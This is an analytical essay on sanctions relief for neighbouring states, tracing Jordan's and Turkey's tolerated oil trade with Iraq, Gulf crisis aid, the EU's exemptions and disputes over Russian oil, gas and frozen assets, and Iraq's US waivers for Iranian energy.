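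Iraq's threat was also more credible by then. In the early 1990s Jordan was almost its only customer, and a cut in supplies would have hurt both countries. But the Council removed the limit on Iraq's legal oil exports in December 1999, and Iraq reopened a pipeline to Syria in November 2000. By March 2002 the pipeline carried roughly 200,000 barrels a day, about twice what Jordan took. Iraq could now easily replace Jordan as a customer, though Jordan still had no easy way to replace Iraq as a supplier.

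When the Council authorised the oil-for-food programme in 1995, it could have included Jordan's purchases and had the payments go to a UN account. An American official told the inquiry that everyone would have been happy if Jordan had agreed to join and pay more, but that nobody could expect it to do so. A side payment could have covered the difference in price, but nobody seems to have offered one.

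Jordan signed its last protocol with Saddam Hussein's government in November 2002, when an American invasion already looked likely. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Jordan also bought 7.7 million barrels from the Iraqi terminal at Khor al-Amaya in the Persian Gulf in early 2003, with American help. This was the largest series of smuggling transactions under the oil-for-food programme. Iraq received nearly $54 million, or about $7 a barrel, when its legal exports were selling for nearly $28.

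The war began on 19 March 2003, and the trade ended when Saddam Hussein's government fell in April. Iraq still had about $444 million in its trade account in Jordan. The Council lifted the trade sanctions on 22 May. For the previous twelve years, Jordan had been supposed to look for another supplier.

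## Turkey's losses, the Gulf crisis aid and the tolerated oil trade

On 7 August 1990, the day after the Security Council banned trade with Iraq, Turkey's cabinet shut the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Turkish coast. It also froze Iraqi and Kuwaiti assets and stopped imports, transit trade and all exports except food and medical supplies. Unlike Jordan, which asked for relief and kept buying Iraqi oil, Turkey complied before bargaining. Within months, donors had pledged Turkey billions of dollars. By the late 1990s, Turkish lorries were bringing in Iraqi fuel, and the US government was formally excusing the trade so that it could keep giving Turkey aid.

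### What Turkey gave up

*İngiliz Kaynaklarına Göre Körfez Krizi'nin Türkiye Ekonomisine Etkileri* (Kahraman, 2026) examines the crisis's effects on the Turkish economy, mainly using the papers of British diplomats in Ankara, who followed the damage closely. The pipeline had earned Turkey $255 million in 1989, and that income stopped at once.

Turkey also had to replace the oil it had bought from Iraq. British officials expected this to cost $500 million in a full year. They assumed that Turkey would otherwise have kept paying Iraq a fixed $20 a barrel, and that other suppliers would charge $4 or $5 more. As with Jordan's discount, the invasion caused part of that price difference. The estimate also looks high, because it implies replacing 100 to 125 million barrels a year, and Turkey imported roughly 135 million barrels of crude from all its suppliers in 1989.

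Turkey's exports to Iraq fell from $445 million in 1989 to $122 million in 1991, and its exports to Kuwait from $168 million to $16 million. Together the two countries had taken about 5 per cent of Turkey's exports. Officials doubted that Turkey could find other buyers for the textiles and basic manufactures, because much of what it sold to Iraq could not compete in Europe. Turkey's total exports still rose in both 1990 and 1991, from $11.6 billion in 1989 to $13.6 billion in 1991. Trade with Iraq was already shrinking before the embargo, because Iraq had lost the credit lines it used to pay for most of its imports.

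Road haulage lost a much larger share of its business. About 44 per cent of the freight that Turkish lorries carried abroad in 1989 went to Iraq. This freight earned $260 million of the industry's $615 million in foreign currency. *The Scotsman*, a British newspaper cited by Kahraman, called road haulage Turkey's largest employer after farming.

Turkish building firms had worked on dams and power stations in Iraq since the early 1980s, though only 19 were still there in March 1990, down from 37. They stopped work on 16 August. The contractors' association told the British ambassador that ten firms had lost $557 million in Iraq and Kuwait, about half of it lost by ENKA. The largest items were abandoned machinery and the bank guarantees the firms had given their clients. These were one-time losses, and the invasion would have caused some of those in Kuwait even without an embargo.

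The losses fell unevenly within Turkey, which the national figures don't show. Farmers and small manufacturers in the south-east, around Gaziantep, Diyarbakır and Hatay, had supplied Iraq with fruit, vegetables and flour products. The British officials thought this trade mattered far more to the region than to Turkey as a whole. Within days of the embargo, the head of a Turkish exporters' association asked for new credit for the region's exporters and more time to repay their loans. This relief would have been cheap and targeted at the firms that had lost their customers.

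The sum of these figures is a rough estimate of the loss under the UN's 1993 method, which includes only the links that the sanctions cut.

| Loss | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fees | $255m a year | Earnings in 1989 |
| Dearer oil | up to $500m a year | British estimate, probably too high |
| Exports to Iraq and Kuwait | $474m a year | Fall from 1989 to 1991, before subtracting imported inputs |
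| Haulage to Iraq | $260m a year | Earnings in 1989 |
| Recurring total | about $1.5bn a year | |
| Contractors' losses | $557m, once | Claim by the contractors' association |

The table omits up to $100 million of transit income that may overlap with haulage. It also omits wages sent home by Turks working in Iraq and Kuwait, but there were only about 7,000 of them at the end of 1989. Even at $10,000 each, those wages would have come to $70 million. A strict assessor could therefore have justified roughly $2 billion for the first year.

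### Estimates from $5 billion to $100 billion

Public estimates were much higher. In October 1990 *The Scotsman* put the cost of closing the pipeline at about £1.3 billion ($2.5 billion) a year and reported that total losses might reach £4 billion. The pipeline estimate is almost ten times the pipeline's fees. It is close to Turkey's bill for imported crude in 1989, about $2.46 billion, so someone may have counted the whole cost of the oil and not just the increase. The newspaper does not seem to have explained the estimate.

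*Turkey's Meager Harvest of Gulf Promises*, a May 1991 commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, put the cost to Turkey over twelve months at $5 billion. It listed more than $2 billion for the pipeline, a fall in tourism income from $2.5 billion to $1.1 billion, lost remittances, and $3.8 billion of "disrupted" exports to Islamic countries. These items add up to more than $7 billion, so the total must have been calculated some other way. The export forecast also proved wrong. According to the Turkish central bank figures that Kahraman reproduces, exports to Islamic countries rose from $2.3 billion in 1989 to $2.6 billion in 1991. Tourism income also recovered, to $2.6 billion in 1991. Fear of war had caused its slump, and Turkey would have suffered that as Iraq's neighbour even without an embargo.

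Later estimates covered longer periods and gave less detail.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Twelve months from the start of the crisis | Pipeline, tourism, remittances and exports | Commentary in The Christian Science Monitor |
| $80–100 billion | Ten years to August 2000 | "Losses", with no breakdown | Unnamed economists, in a Turkish newspaper |
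| $5–50 billion | Unstated; quoted in February 2003 | Lost trade with Iraq | Unnamed sources in Turkey |

The highest range for Turkey's losses, equivalent to $8 billion to $10 billion a year, comes from *Turkey Suffers Heavy Economic Cost* (2000), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that cites the *Turkish Daily News*. This range is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The head of Gaziantep's trade chamber put Turkey's trade with Iraq before the crisis at almost $4 billion a year. Even if Turkey had lost all of that trade, and all of it had been profit, the loss would have been about $4 billion a year, or $40 billion over ten years. His own figures were high too. He said that Turkey had earned more than $500 million a year from selling live animals, but its total exports to Iraq were worth less than that in 1989.

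The economists may have counted wider harm. Business leaders in Gaziantep blamed the embargo for unemployment, migration out of the south-east, and an increase in attacks by the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group fighting for Kurdish self-rule. Unemployment may well have helped the group recruit, but its campaign had begun years before the embargo, so it would be very hard to justify counting the cost of that war as a cost of sanctions.

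If the recurring loss of $1.5 billion a year had continued unchanged for ten years, it would have come to $15 billion. The actual loss from the links that existed in 1990 was probably smaller, because two of the four items shrank. The pipeline reopened in December 1996 under the oil-for-food programme, and the Council let Iraq sell extra oil to cover Turkey's transit fees. World oil prices also fell. Iraq's legal exports averaged under $12 a barrel for most of 1998, so a fixed price of $20 would then have been a bad deal for Turkey. The higher estimates might be justified if trade would have grown after 1990 as Iraq rebuilt from its war with Iran, but nobody can check how much it would have grown.

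Oxford Business Group's *Turkey Feels the Pressure* (2010), an article written in February 2003, gives the range of $5 billion to $50 billion. It reports that the United States disputed the figures but accepted that Turkey had lost money, and it does not give the American reasons. The United States had good reason to doubt the upper figure, which is more than three times a generous ten-year total. It also had an interest in a low number, because when the article was written it was negotiating with Turkey over what Turkey should receive for its help in a new war.

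### The donors' group

In September 1990 the United States and other donors formed the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group to organise aid for countries hurt by the crisis. The US Treasury chaired it, and its members included western European governments, Japan and the Gulf monarchies. The group had no fund of its own. Each donor decided how much to give, to whom and in what form, while the group compared pledges and pressed for more. It focused mainly on Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, the three "frontline states".

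Its record with Turkey is the easiest to follow. By Kahraman's account, members promised Turkey $3.696 billion in bilateral aid. The European Community added loans of 175 million ecus, its unit of account, worth about $240 million. Smaller items brought the total to $4.2 billion. By 20 May 1991, nearly three months after the fighting ended, Turkey had received $1.9 billion, or 45 per cent. The commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, published earlier that month, gave similar figures of $4 billion promised and $1.6 billion received. The United States and Saudi Arabia also promised equipment worth $1.5 billion, but Kahraman found no evidence of what became of it.

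The headline total includes loans at face value alongside gifts. The European loans were interest-free, with no repayments due for ten years. Under the method of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, between 33 and 50 per cent of such a loan counts as a gift, so the $240 million European contribution was worth $80 million to $120 million to Turkey. The United States also relaxed its quotas on Turkish textiles, which cost its treasury almost nothing but could not replace the customers Turkey had lost in Iraq.

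The prevailing view in Turkey was that the country had been left to pay for the coalition's war, and the slow payments gave some reason for it. By the narrow estimate of Turkey's losses, though, donors did fairly well. The $1.9 billion they had paid by May 1991 was more than the recurring loss for a full year, though it would cover less if much of it had to be repaid. But donors had pledged money for an emergency, and the embargo lasted until 2003. A government judging the bargain in 1991 might have accepted it, but by 2000 Turkish exporters had lost a decade of trade and remembered mainly that the money had come late.

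Debt relief was worth more to Egypt than any of this. In 1990 the United States cancelled about $7 billion that Egypt owed for weapons. In May 1991 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that renegotiates official loans, agreed to halve Egypt's debt to its members in stages. The United States also wrote off about $700 million of Jordan's debt, but only after Jordan made peace with Israel in 1994, so the relief rewarded the peace treaty rather than the enforcement of sanctions.

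### Need and strategic weight

Egypt and Turkey were not among the 21 states that took claims to the Security Council under Article 50. They had little reason to do so, since a claim could only lead to an appeal to donors, and they dealt directly with donor governments that wanted something from them.

A British Foreign Office department wrote to the embassy in Ankara that there were political reasons to support Turkey's requests, given its strong backing for the coalition, and that it was important to stand by the Turks because they controlled Iraq's pipeline. Turkey had also let American aircraft use its bases. President Turgut Özal wanted to send troops to Saudi Arabia as well, but the army refused. Egypt did send troops there. It had no border with Iraq to police, so its value to donors was military and diplomatic.

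Donors did not allocate aid in order of need. The World Bank estimated that the crisis cost Jordan about 30 per cent of its national product and Egypt 4 per cent. Turkey's trade figures imply a national product of $80 billion in 1989 and $109 billion in 1990, so even a loss of $5 billion would have been about 5 or 6 per cent, and the narrow estimate of $1.5 billion is under 2 per cent. Yet the aid pledged to Turkey alone came close to the World Bank's total lending to eleven of the Article 50 claimants in its 1992 financial year.

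Strategic weight does not explain all of the aid. Jordan was on the donors' list even though its king opposed the war and Washington had stopped describing it as a frontline state. But donors outside the region had reason to fear that Jordan's economy would collapse, so need and strategy were both reasons to help it. Bangladesh and Sri Lanka are better evidence that strategic weight mattered, because they had lost jobs and export markets but could do little to help or harm the coalition. They went through the whole Article 50 procedure and then had to join a collective complaint that the response was inadequate.

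Much of this aid makes sense even if its only purpose was to keep sanctions working. Turkey's pipeline was one of Iraq's two main export routes, and a few billion dollars was a modest price for keeping it shut. Aid to Egypt makes much less sense on those terms, because Egypt had no Iraqi oil to stop. Donors were paying for membership of a military coalition as well as for enforcement, and the totals do not separate the two.

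### Fuel in spare tanks

Aid from abroad went largely to the government in Ankara, but hauliers and traders in the south-east had lost most. They responded by sending lorries into Iraq, which returned through the Kurdish-held north with fuel in spare tanks. The fuel was diesel and other refined products, not crude oil. The Congressional Research Service cites an American estimate that the trade amounted to 40,000 to 80,000 barrels a day in March 2002, on as many as 1,000 lorries. With 1,000 lorries, each would have carried 40 to 80 barrels, or roughly 6,000 to 13,000 litres, so the fuel in the spare tanks was the main cargo.

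The Turkish government not only tolerated this trade but also regulated and taxed the imports. Turkey and Iraq put the trade under a protocol that they renegotiated periodically, as Jordan and Iraq had done. Turkey tried and failed to have the trade legalised, and it lacked even the ambiguous letter that the 661 Committee had sent to Jordan.

Most forms of relief cost some treasury money, but taxing the fuel raised revenue for the government receiving the relief, even though the trade breached the embargo. A government in that position has a motive to keep the trade going, which may be one reason Iraq's neighbours opposed the border controls proposed in 2001.

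Iraq earned about $807 million from the Turkish protocol on the higher estimate, which is surprisingly little for the volume of the trade. At $20 a barrel, roughly the price of Iraq's legal oil in the spring of 2002, 40,000 to 80,000 barrels a day would have been worth $300 million to $590 million a year. Either the trade ran at that level for only two or three years, or Iraq sold the fuel well below the market price and left most of the profit to drivers, middlemen and the Turkish treasury. If Iraq sold at such a discount, the trade gave Turkey more relief for every dollar that reached Baghdad.

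The tolerated oil trade did not satisfy Turkey's south-east. Xinhua reported that in August 2000 the head of Gaziantep's chamber of industry was still calling the 1990s "lost years" and urging the government to work for an end to the embargo. Turkey was by then preparing to send an ambassador back to Baghdad. Smuggling fuel into Turkey in spare tanks could employ drivers, but it could not bring back the Gulf markets that Turkish exporters had reached through Iraq.

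### The American waivers

The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations issued waivers for Turkey like the yearly ones that kept American aid flowing to Jordan despite its oil purchases. Two waivers, from December 1998 and October 2002, cover both countries. To set aside the penalty for a violation, Washington had to acknowledge the violation, so the policy was hardly secret.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined Iraq's illicit oil trade after Saddam Hussein's fall. Norm Coleman, its Republican chairman, wanted to expose corruption in the UN's oil-for-food programme. At a hearing in November 2004, Carl Levin, its senior Democrat, argued that most of Iraq's illicit money had come from outside the programme. The hearing record, *How Saddam Hussein Abused the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), shows that Levin cited Iraq Survey Group figures attributing about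 three-quarters of the money to sales to neighbours under trade protocols. He said the world, including the United States, had known of the sales and "winked at them".

Levin's staff went further in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Illegal Surcharges on Oil-for-Food Contracts and Illegal Oil Shipments* (May 2005), concluding that Iraq had obtained much of its illicit income with the "knowledge and tacit approval" of the United States and other Council members. The report also described how the United States helped Jordan buy oil at Khor al-Amaya in early 2003. Tankers sailed through the Gulf with the full knowledge of a naval force under an American commander. Jordan was supposed to be storing the oil in case the war cut off its supply, but its government sold it at a large profit.

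These were the findings of the minority party's staff, and they suited Democrats who thought that Republicans were blaming the UN for its members' failures. But the main point does not depend on anyone's motives, because the waivers are official documents that administrations of both parties signed. Coleman's staff estimated Iraq's illicit income much higher, at $21.3 billion, but attributed $13.5 billion of it to protocols and other oil smuggling, so on their figures too most of the money came from outside the UN programme.

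Levin thought Washington had tolerated the oil trade to keep the neighbours' support for the rest of the sanctions and to serve other foreign policy aims. This is plausible for Jordan and Turkey. American and British aircraft patrolled northern Iraq from Turkish bases throughout the 1990s, and a dispute over diesel could have put those patrols at risk. Syria is harder to explain this way. In February 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell reported that Syria's president had promised, three times in one meeting, to put his oil trade with Iraq under UN control. Syria bought more oil instead, paying Iraq over $1 billion a year. A year later an American official told *The Washington Post* that the United States had to "be pragmatic" and would not let the pipeline damage relations with Syria.

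The senators disagreed about how much harm tolerating the trade had done. Levin argued that the sanctions had still worked, since Iraq never rebuilt its forces and its military spending after 1991 was a small fraction of what it had been. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the parent committee, quoted the Iraq Survey Group's finding that illicit revenue "drove the explosive growth in Iraq's military imports". Both can be right, because imports can grow quickly from almost nothing and remain small. By Levin's account, most of Iraq's forbidden military equipment seems to have arrived through the protocols, not through abuse of the UN programme. This is more worrying for anyone designing relief, because tolerated trade had given Iraq suppliers and delivery routes as well as income. The investigators named Jordan and Syria, not Turkey, as the main sources of the equipment.

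### The bargain of 2003

Turkey's old losses came up again when the United States planned to invade Iraq. Washington wanted to send troops through Turkey to open a second front, and in February 2003 the two governments were discussing what Turkey would receive in return. The payment would be for access to Turkish territory and the expected cost of a war, not for enforcing sanctions, although Turkish negotiators had the previous decade in mind.

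Press reports at the time put the likely package at $4 billion to $15 billion. The Turkish government had been seeking $25 billion to $30 billion, according to Oxford Business Group's *Iraq War Bill Tallied as IMF Loans USD701m* (2010), an article written in April 2003. Estimates of Turkey's losses from the earlier war ran as high as $50 billion, which made the request look moderate at home. Turkey also had reason to settle the terms before the war began. In August 1990 it had closed its pipeline first, and nine months later it was still waiting for more than half of the promised money. In 2003 officials prepared a draft financial agreement while American engineers were only starting work on Turkish bases and ports.

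On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament failed to approve the American deployment, and the large package lapsed. Deutsche Bank estimated in April that the war would cost Turkey about $3.5 billion, including $3 billion in lost tourism and only about $300 million in lost exports to Iraq. The Turkish government had asked for at least seven times that total. Washington later approved a grant of $1 billion, which Turkey could convert into as much as $8.5 billion of loans and loan guarantees, provided it kept to the economic reforms it had agreed with the International Monetary Fund.

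## Exemptions for neighbours in sanctions on Russia and Iran

A state that loses trade because of sanctions imposed outside the UN cannot make an Article 50 claim. It has to bargain with the governments that impose them, and its success depends largely on whether it has a vote. The European Union's 27 members adopt sanctions unanimously, and most of their economic sanctions on Russia lapse unless they renew them every six months. One exposed member can therefore hold up a measure until the others offer it an exemption, a delay or a guarantee. Such a member is not strictly a third state, because it helps impose the sanctions, but it can lose as much as one. Iraq has no vote on American sanctions against its neighbour Iran, so it needs Washington's permission to keep trading with Iran.

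### The exemption for pipeline oil

In May 2022, about ten weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission proposed a complete ban on Russian oil. Hungary was probably the strongest opponent. It received its oil through the southern branch of the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine and also supplied Slovakia and Czechia. All three countries are landlocked. Emerging Europe reported that after more than three weeks of argument, the EU's leaders settled for a weaker ban with a "temporary" exemption for these countries. The ban covered oil that arrived by sea but not pipeline oil.

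The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/879* (2022) exempts pipeline crude "until the Council decides" otherwise. The members concerned are meant to find other supplies as soon as possible, but the regulation sets no date or target. Because the exemption has no end date, the other members need Hungary's consent to end it, whereas with an end date Hungary would need every other member's consent to extend it.

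Other EU members received temporary exemptions. Bulgaria could import Russian oil by sea until the end of 2024, and Croatia could buy one refinery feedstock until the end of 2023 if it had no other source and the Commission did not object. Until December 2023, Czechia could keep buying fuel that Slovakia made from Russian crude, but no more than its average over the previous five years.

| Relief | End date when granted | What happened |
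|---|---|---|
| Pipeline crude for Hungary and Slovakia | None | Still in force in late 2026 |
| Pipeline crude for Czechia | None | Czechia switched to other crude in 2025 |
| Pipeline crude for Germany and Poland | None | The EU ended it in June 2023, with their agreement |
| Fuel from Russian crude for Czechia | December 2023 | The EU extended it twice, to June 2025 |
| Seaborne oil for Bulgaria | December 2024 | Bulgaria stopped importing crude early, in March 2024 |

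The table only partly supports the claim that exemptions without an end date tend to last. Three of the five countries with open-ended permission gave it up. Without an end date, each country could decide for itself when to stop, and Hungary and Slovakia wanted to keep buying.

Hungary and Slovakia have defended the exemption since. During talks on the twelfth sanctions package in late 2023, Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said his government had defeated a proposed deadline for the exemption, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán cabinet*. He argued that the pipeline from the Croatian coast was too small to replace Druzhba. The Hungarian oil company MOL, which owns the main refineries in both countries, has long disputed that pipeline's capacity and fees with its Croatian operator. Without an independent test of the capacity, it is hard to tell how far Hungary was unable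 to switch rather than unwilling.

Around the end of 2022, when Slovakia won a further exemption to sell Ukraine fuel made from Russian crude, its refinery, Slovnaft, planned to cut Russia's share of its crude from nearly 100 per cent to about 60 per cent within a year, according to Arab News' *Slovakia gets EU exemption to export Russian-origin oil products to Ukraine*. In 2025 Russia's share was still about 86 per cent, since only 662,000 of the 4.8 million tonnes Slovnaft processed came from outside Russia, according to Origo's *Újabb haladékot kapott Magyarország és Szlovákia az orosz energiahordozókra* (2026). CREA's *The Last Mile*, a joint report by two research groups that favour a faster exit from Russian fuel, concludes that Hungary and Slovakia exploited an exemption meant to give them time.

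The exemption can be valuable to Hungary, which received more than 8.5 million tonnes of Russian oil (about 62 million barrels) in 2025. At that volume, every $10 of discount on a barrel would save it about $620 million a year. Like Jordan's purchases from Iraq, these purchases also provide revenue to the sanctioned country. CREA's figures for July 2026, cited in Vedomosti's *США продлили Венгрии исключение из санкций на закупку российской нефти* (2026), imply that Hungary and Slovakia paid Russia about €380 million for pipeline crude that month.

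If pipeline supplies stop for reasons beyond a landlocked member's control, the regulation lets it import Russian crude by sea until they resume. After Russian attacks put the Druzhba pipeline out of action, the Commission confirmed that Hungary could use this clause but said that neither Hungary nor Slovakia was in an energy crisis, according to Babel.

In November 2026 MOL asked for EU money for the first time to help it stop using Russian oil. György Bacsa, head of its Hungarian business, said the company would be technically ready by the end of 2027 but needed better pipelines, and warned that higher energy prices could cause unrest. Environmental rules restrict EU spending on fossil-fuel projects, though the Commission did not rule out talks, according to 24tv.ua's *Венгрия просит у ЕС деньги на отказ от российских ресурсов*. Financing a replacement route was the obvious step in 2022,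 but permission to keep buying Russian oil gave both sides little reason to pay for one over the next four years.

### Gas, and Slovakia's hold on the eighteenth package

The Commission chose a different legal route for Russian gas, proposing in June 2025 to phase it out through a trade and energy law. Such a law needs only a qualified majority of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, so Hungary and Slovakia could not block it by themselves. They instead held up the eighteenth package of sanctions on Russia, which did need their votes.

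Slovakia held out longest. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, wanted to keep buying gas under a contract with Russia's Gazprom that runs to 2034. He also wanted protection against higher prices and a claim for damages if Slovakia broke the contract. The Commission gave him written assurances about supply emergencies, transit charges and legal claims, but no exemption. Fico dropped his objection in July, and the Council adopted the package the next day. In January 2026 the other members passed the gas law despite opposition from Hungary and Slovakia. It requires Hungary to stop importing Russian gas by autumn 2027.

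Both governments had made the same arguments about geography and dependence in 2022, so the difference in outcome is good evidence that the vote mattered. A veto over the oil ban secured an open-ended exemption from it, while a veto over a different measure delayed that measure by weeks and secured promises. The gas deadline has not yet taken effect, and a supply crisis in 2027 could still delay it. Hungary's new government, which took office after the April 2026 election, wants to end its dependence on Russian energy only by 2035, according to TASS's *US extends exemptions for Hungary from sanctions on oil, gas supplies*.

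### Belgium and the frozen assets

Belgium does not border Russia, but it holds most of the Russian central bank's money frozen in the EU. Mediafax's *Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă* puts the EU total at about €210 billion, of which about €185 billion is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds and settles securities for other financial institutions. In 2025 the Commission proposed using these assets to back a large loan to Ukraine.

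Belgium feared that a court might one day order the money returned. Its foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, put the possible bill at more than €200 billion, nearly a third of Belgium's annual output, and said the country could not pay it alone. Belgium wanted the other members to agree beforehand to share the liability, and when they did not, it blocked the plan in December 2025. "That solidarity never materialized," Prévot said in August 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU countries must agree on solidarity provisions*. He thought other governments had seen the same risks and did not want to share them.

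A guarantee costs nothing unless somebody wins a claim, but the possible loss here was so large that governments would not sign one, even though supporters of the plan considered the risk small. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued the Russian central bank in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). The EU tells its members not to enforce judgments that contradict its sanctions, but it cannot instruct courts outside the EU, where Euroclear may hold assets.

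The EU instead borrowed €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia voted to allow this on condition that it created no financial obligations for them, so the other members took on a larger share of the cost. Belgium no longer needed a guarantee and did not receive one.

Belgium had power partly because the assets were held there. Supporters of the original loan believed a qualified majority could have approved it, but the other governments were unwilling to override Belgium. Hungary and Slovakia had no such leverage. In December 2025 the EU used emergency economic powers to make the freeze indefinite by qualified majority, so neither could threaten to end it at the next six-monthly renewal.

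The demand for shared liability remains unmet. In October 2026 Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, told parliament that the Commission had assured him it would propose no new operation with the frozen Russian assets, according to LB.ua's *Премєр Бельгії відкинув відновлення переговорів про передачу Україні заморожених російських активів* (2026). Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in November that any transfer would need guarantees from member states until the war ended or Euroclear no longer had to return the money. Prévot remains open to a transfer if those terms are met first.

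### Money for closed borders

Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have a stronger claim to be called frontline states. The European Commission's *Communication on the EU’s eastern regions bordering Russia, Belarus and Ukraine* (2026) describes cross-border trade as almost completely cut off. Before the war, Russia bought more than 30 per cent of Lithuania's machinery exports and more than 40 per cent of Latvia's processed food exports, and it supplied about half of Finland's wood imports. Rail freight has fallen by as much as 75 to 80 per cent in the worst-hit states. These declines reflect the combined effects of sanctions, the war and border closures that the neighbours ordered for their own security, so they don't measure the cost of sanctions alone.

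The EU has sent these regions a good deal of money, but very little of it because of closed borders or lost trade.

| Money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Interreg funds taken from programmes with Russia and Belarus | €310m | €150m for cooperation inside the EU, €160m for cooperation with Ukraine and Moldova |
| Border equipment for states next to Russia and Belarus | €170m | Surveillance, telecommunications and defence against drones |
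| Just Transition Fund, share of the nine eastern states | €10.1bn | Moving regions away from fossil fuels |
| Transport grants | €9.1bn | Roads, railways and military mobility |
| EastInvest | at least €28bn, a target for 2026–27 | Mostly loans from public development banks |

Interreg, the EU's programme for cooperation between regions in different countries, comes closest to compensation. It redirected €310 million already budgeted for projects with Russia and Belarus, but the Commission concedes that this did not fully make up for the loss. More than half of the money went to cooperation with Ukraine and Moldova. In July, Hungary and Slovakia paid more than the full €310 million for pipeline crude.

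Most of the larger sums belong to programmes with other purposes, which again raises the problem of additionality. A few projects make up for a specific loss. In Imatra, on the Finnish border, €2 million from the Just Transition Fund is helping to turn a shopping centre built for Russian tourists into a factory. But a haulier in Latvia who lost his Russian customers has no EU fund to claim from. The Brussels Times commentary *Eastern Europe’s borderlands* criticises the Commission for relying on reallocated funds and calls for new money in the next long-term budget.

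These five eastern governments had the same veto as Hungary in 2022. They did not use it to demand payment because they wanted the sanctions and usually pressed for tougher ones, so a threat to block them would not have been credible. Governments that might have blocked the sanctions got relief before adoption, whatever their losses, while the five had to ask for help afterwards.

The EU's eastern members are still asking for compensation. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament voted by 414 to 79, with 90 abstentions, for at least €150 million to replace the lost Interreg money and for up to 10 per cent of the relevant EU funds in 2028–2034 (European Parliament, *Itäiset raja-alueet*, 2026). The resolution does not bind the governments that negotiate the EU's long-term budget. But that budget also needs unanimity in the Council, so the eastern members have a second chance to trade their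 votes, this time over something they might credibly refuse.

### American waivers for Hungary and Slovakia

Hungary's EU exemption did not protect it from US sanctions. In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia's largest oil companies, and it can penalise foreign firms that deal with them. Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, obtained relief from President Trump that November. Orbán presented it as a general exemption, while the American side said it was for one year, according to Fakti's *Hungary seeks extension of Russian oil exemption*.

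The American version proved correct. Péter Magyar, who replaced Orbán in 2026, had to ask for more time, and in November the US Treasury extended the waiver to 19 March 2027. It lets MOL buy Druzhba oil from Lukoil and its trading arm, Litasco, if no American person or bank takes part and no other sanctioned party benefits. The United States also extended permission for Hungary's payments for Russian gas, and Slovakia announced a 120-day extension of its own.

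MOL does not expect to finish converting its refineries until the end of 2027, so Hungary would need about three more four-month extensions. It has to show progress before each one, which the EU's exemption never required. Short waivers preserve the grantor's leverage, but they make it difficult for a refinery to plan its purchases.

### Iraq's purchases from Iran

Iraq held such waivers for more than six years. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in November 2018, it let Iraq keep buying Iranian energy for 45 days. Successive administrations renewed the waiver, usually for 30 to 120 days. Iraq had to pay into restricted accounts, which Iran could use to buy food, medicine and other permitted goods. The arrangement resembled Jordan's oil account at its central bank, except that Iraq had written permission with an expiry date.

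Iranian gas has at times fuelled between a third and 40 per cent of Iraq's electricity, at a cost of $4 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Shafaq News' *US pressure puts Iraq's Iranian energy ties at risk*. Washington used renewals of Iraq's sanctions waiver to press it to find other sources, but repeated deadlines did not produce quick results. Iraq was still heavily dependent on Iranian energy when the first Trump administration left office, and when the second let the electricity waiver lapse in March 2025 as part of its "maximum pressure" campaign on Iran.

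Iraq kept importing Iranian gas, a larger trade than the electricity, though it was less certain that it was allowed to pay for it. It also sought a substitute through a proposed swap, in which Turkmenistan would deliver gas to Iran and Iran would pass on about 5 billion cubic metres a year to Iraq. Iran would keep up to 23 per cent of the daily volume as its fee and receive no cash. In July 2026 American officials told an Iraqi delegation that they would not allow the swap before a final peace agreement with Iran, according to Alsumaria's *تقرير*.

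The same visit produced agreements with American firms for new power stations and support for a terminal to import liquefied gas. These projects would eventually replace Iranian energy, as new roads and railways replaced Zambia's southern route, but they could not keep power stations running that summer. Iraq had repeatedly lost thousands of megawatts in recent interruptions to Iranian supplies. War and Iran's own shortages caused some of these interruptions, so they were not all due to the lapsed waiver.

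US decisions followed dealings with Iran more closely than Iraq's needs. Rigzone's *Iran Gets Oil Trading Respite from US* (2026) reported that in June 2026, as part of a deal to end its war with Iran, the United States issued a 60-day licence that let buyers anywhere purchase Iranian oil and pay in dollars. A month later fighting had resumed, and Iraq's request for Turkmen gas failed. In August the US Treasury was again threatening countries that traded with Iran, and Shafaq News' *After Washington's warning* quoted an Iraqi member of parliament who hoped his government could obtain new exemptions by asking for them.

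On 28 September a source told Azhari and Rasheed (*Exclusive-US to grant sanctions waiver for flights between Iran and Iraq's Najaf*, 2026) that Washington was about to grant a one-month waiver letting Iraqi Airways carry pilgrims between Iran and the holy city of Najaf, and might grant a longer one later. This would be a small concession for Washington, because pilgrim flights bring Iran far less money than gas does.

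## Whether payment keeps neighbours enforcing

A government can let a short waiver lapse when a neighbour breaks its terms, but it cannot recover a grant that the neighbour has already spent. This matters because the neighbour first agrees to the sanctions, in public and often under pressure, and then has to keep stopping lorries for years, mostly out of sight. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separated the problem of reaching an international agreement from the problem of enforcing it, and Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, applied the idea to sanctions.

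Drezner cites the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit the embargo. Days later the Soviet government offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina withdrew.

### Joining and complying

Suppose that leaving the border open is worth G a year to a neighbour, and that enforcing the sanctions brings it a benefit, S, such as a weaker enemy next door. Donors offer a yearly payment, T. A neighbour that intends to keep its word will join if T + S ≥ G.

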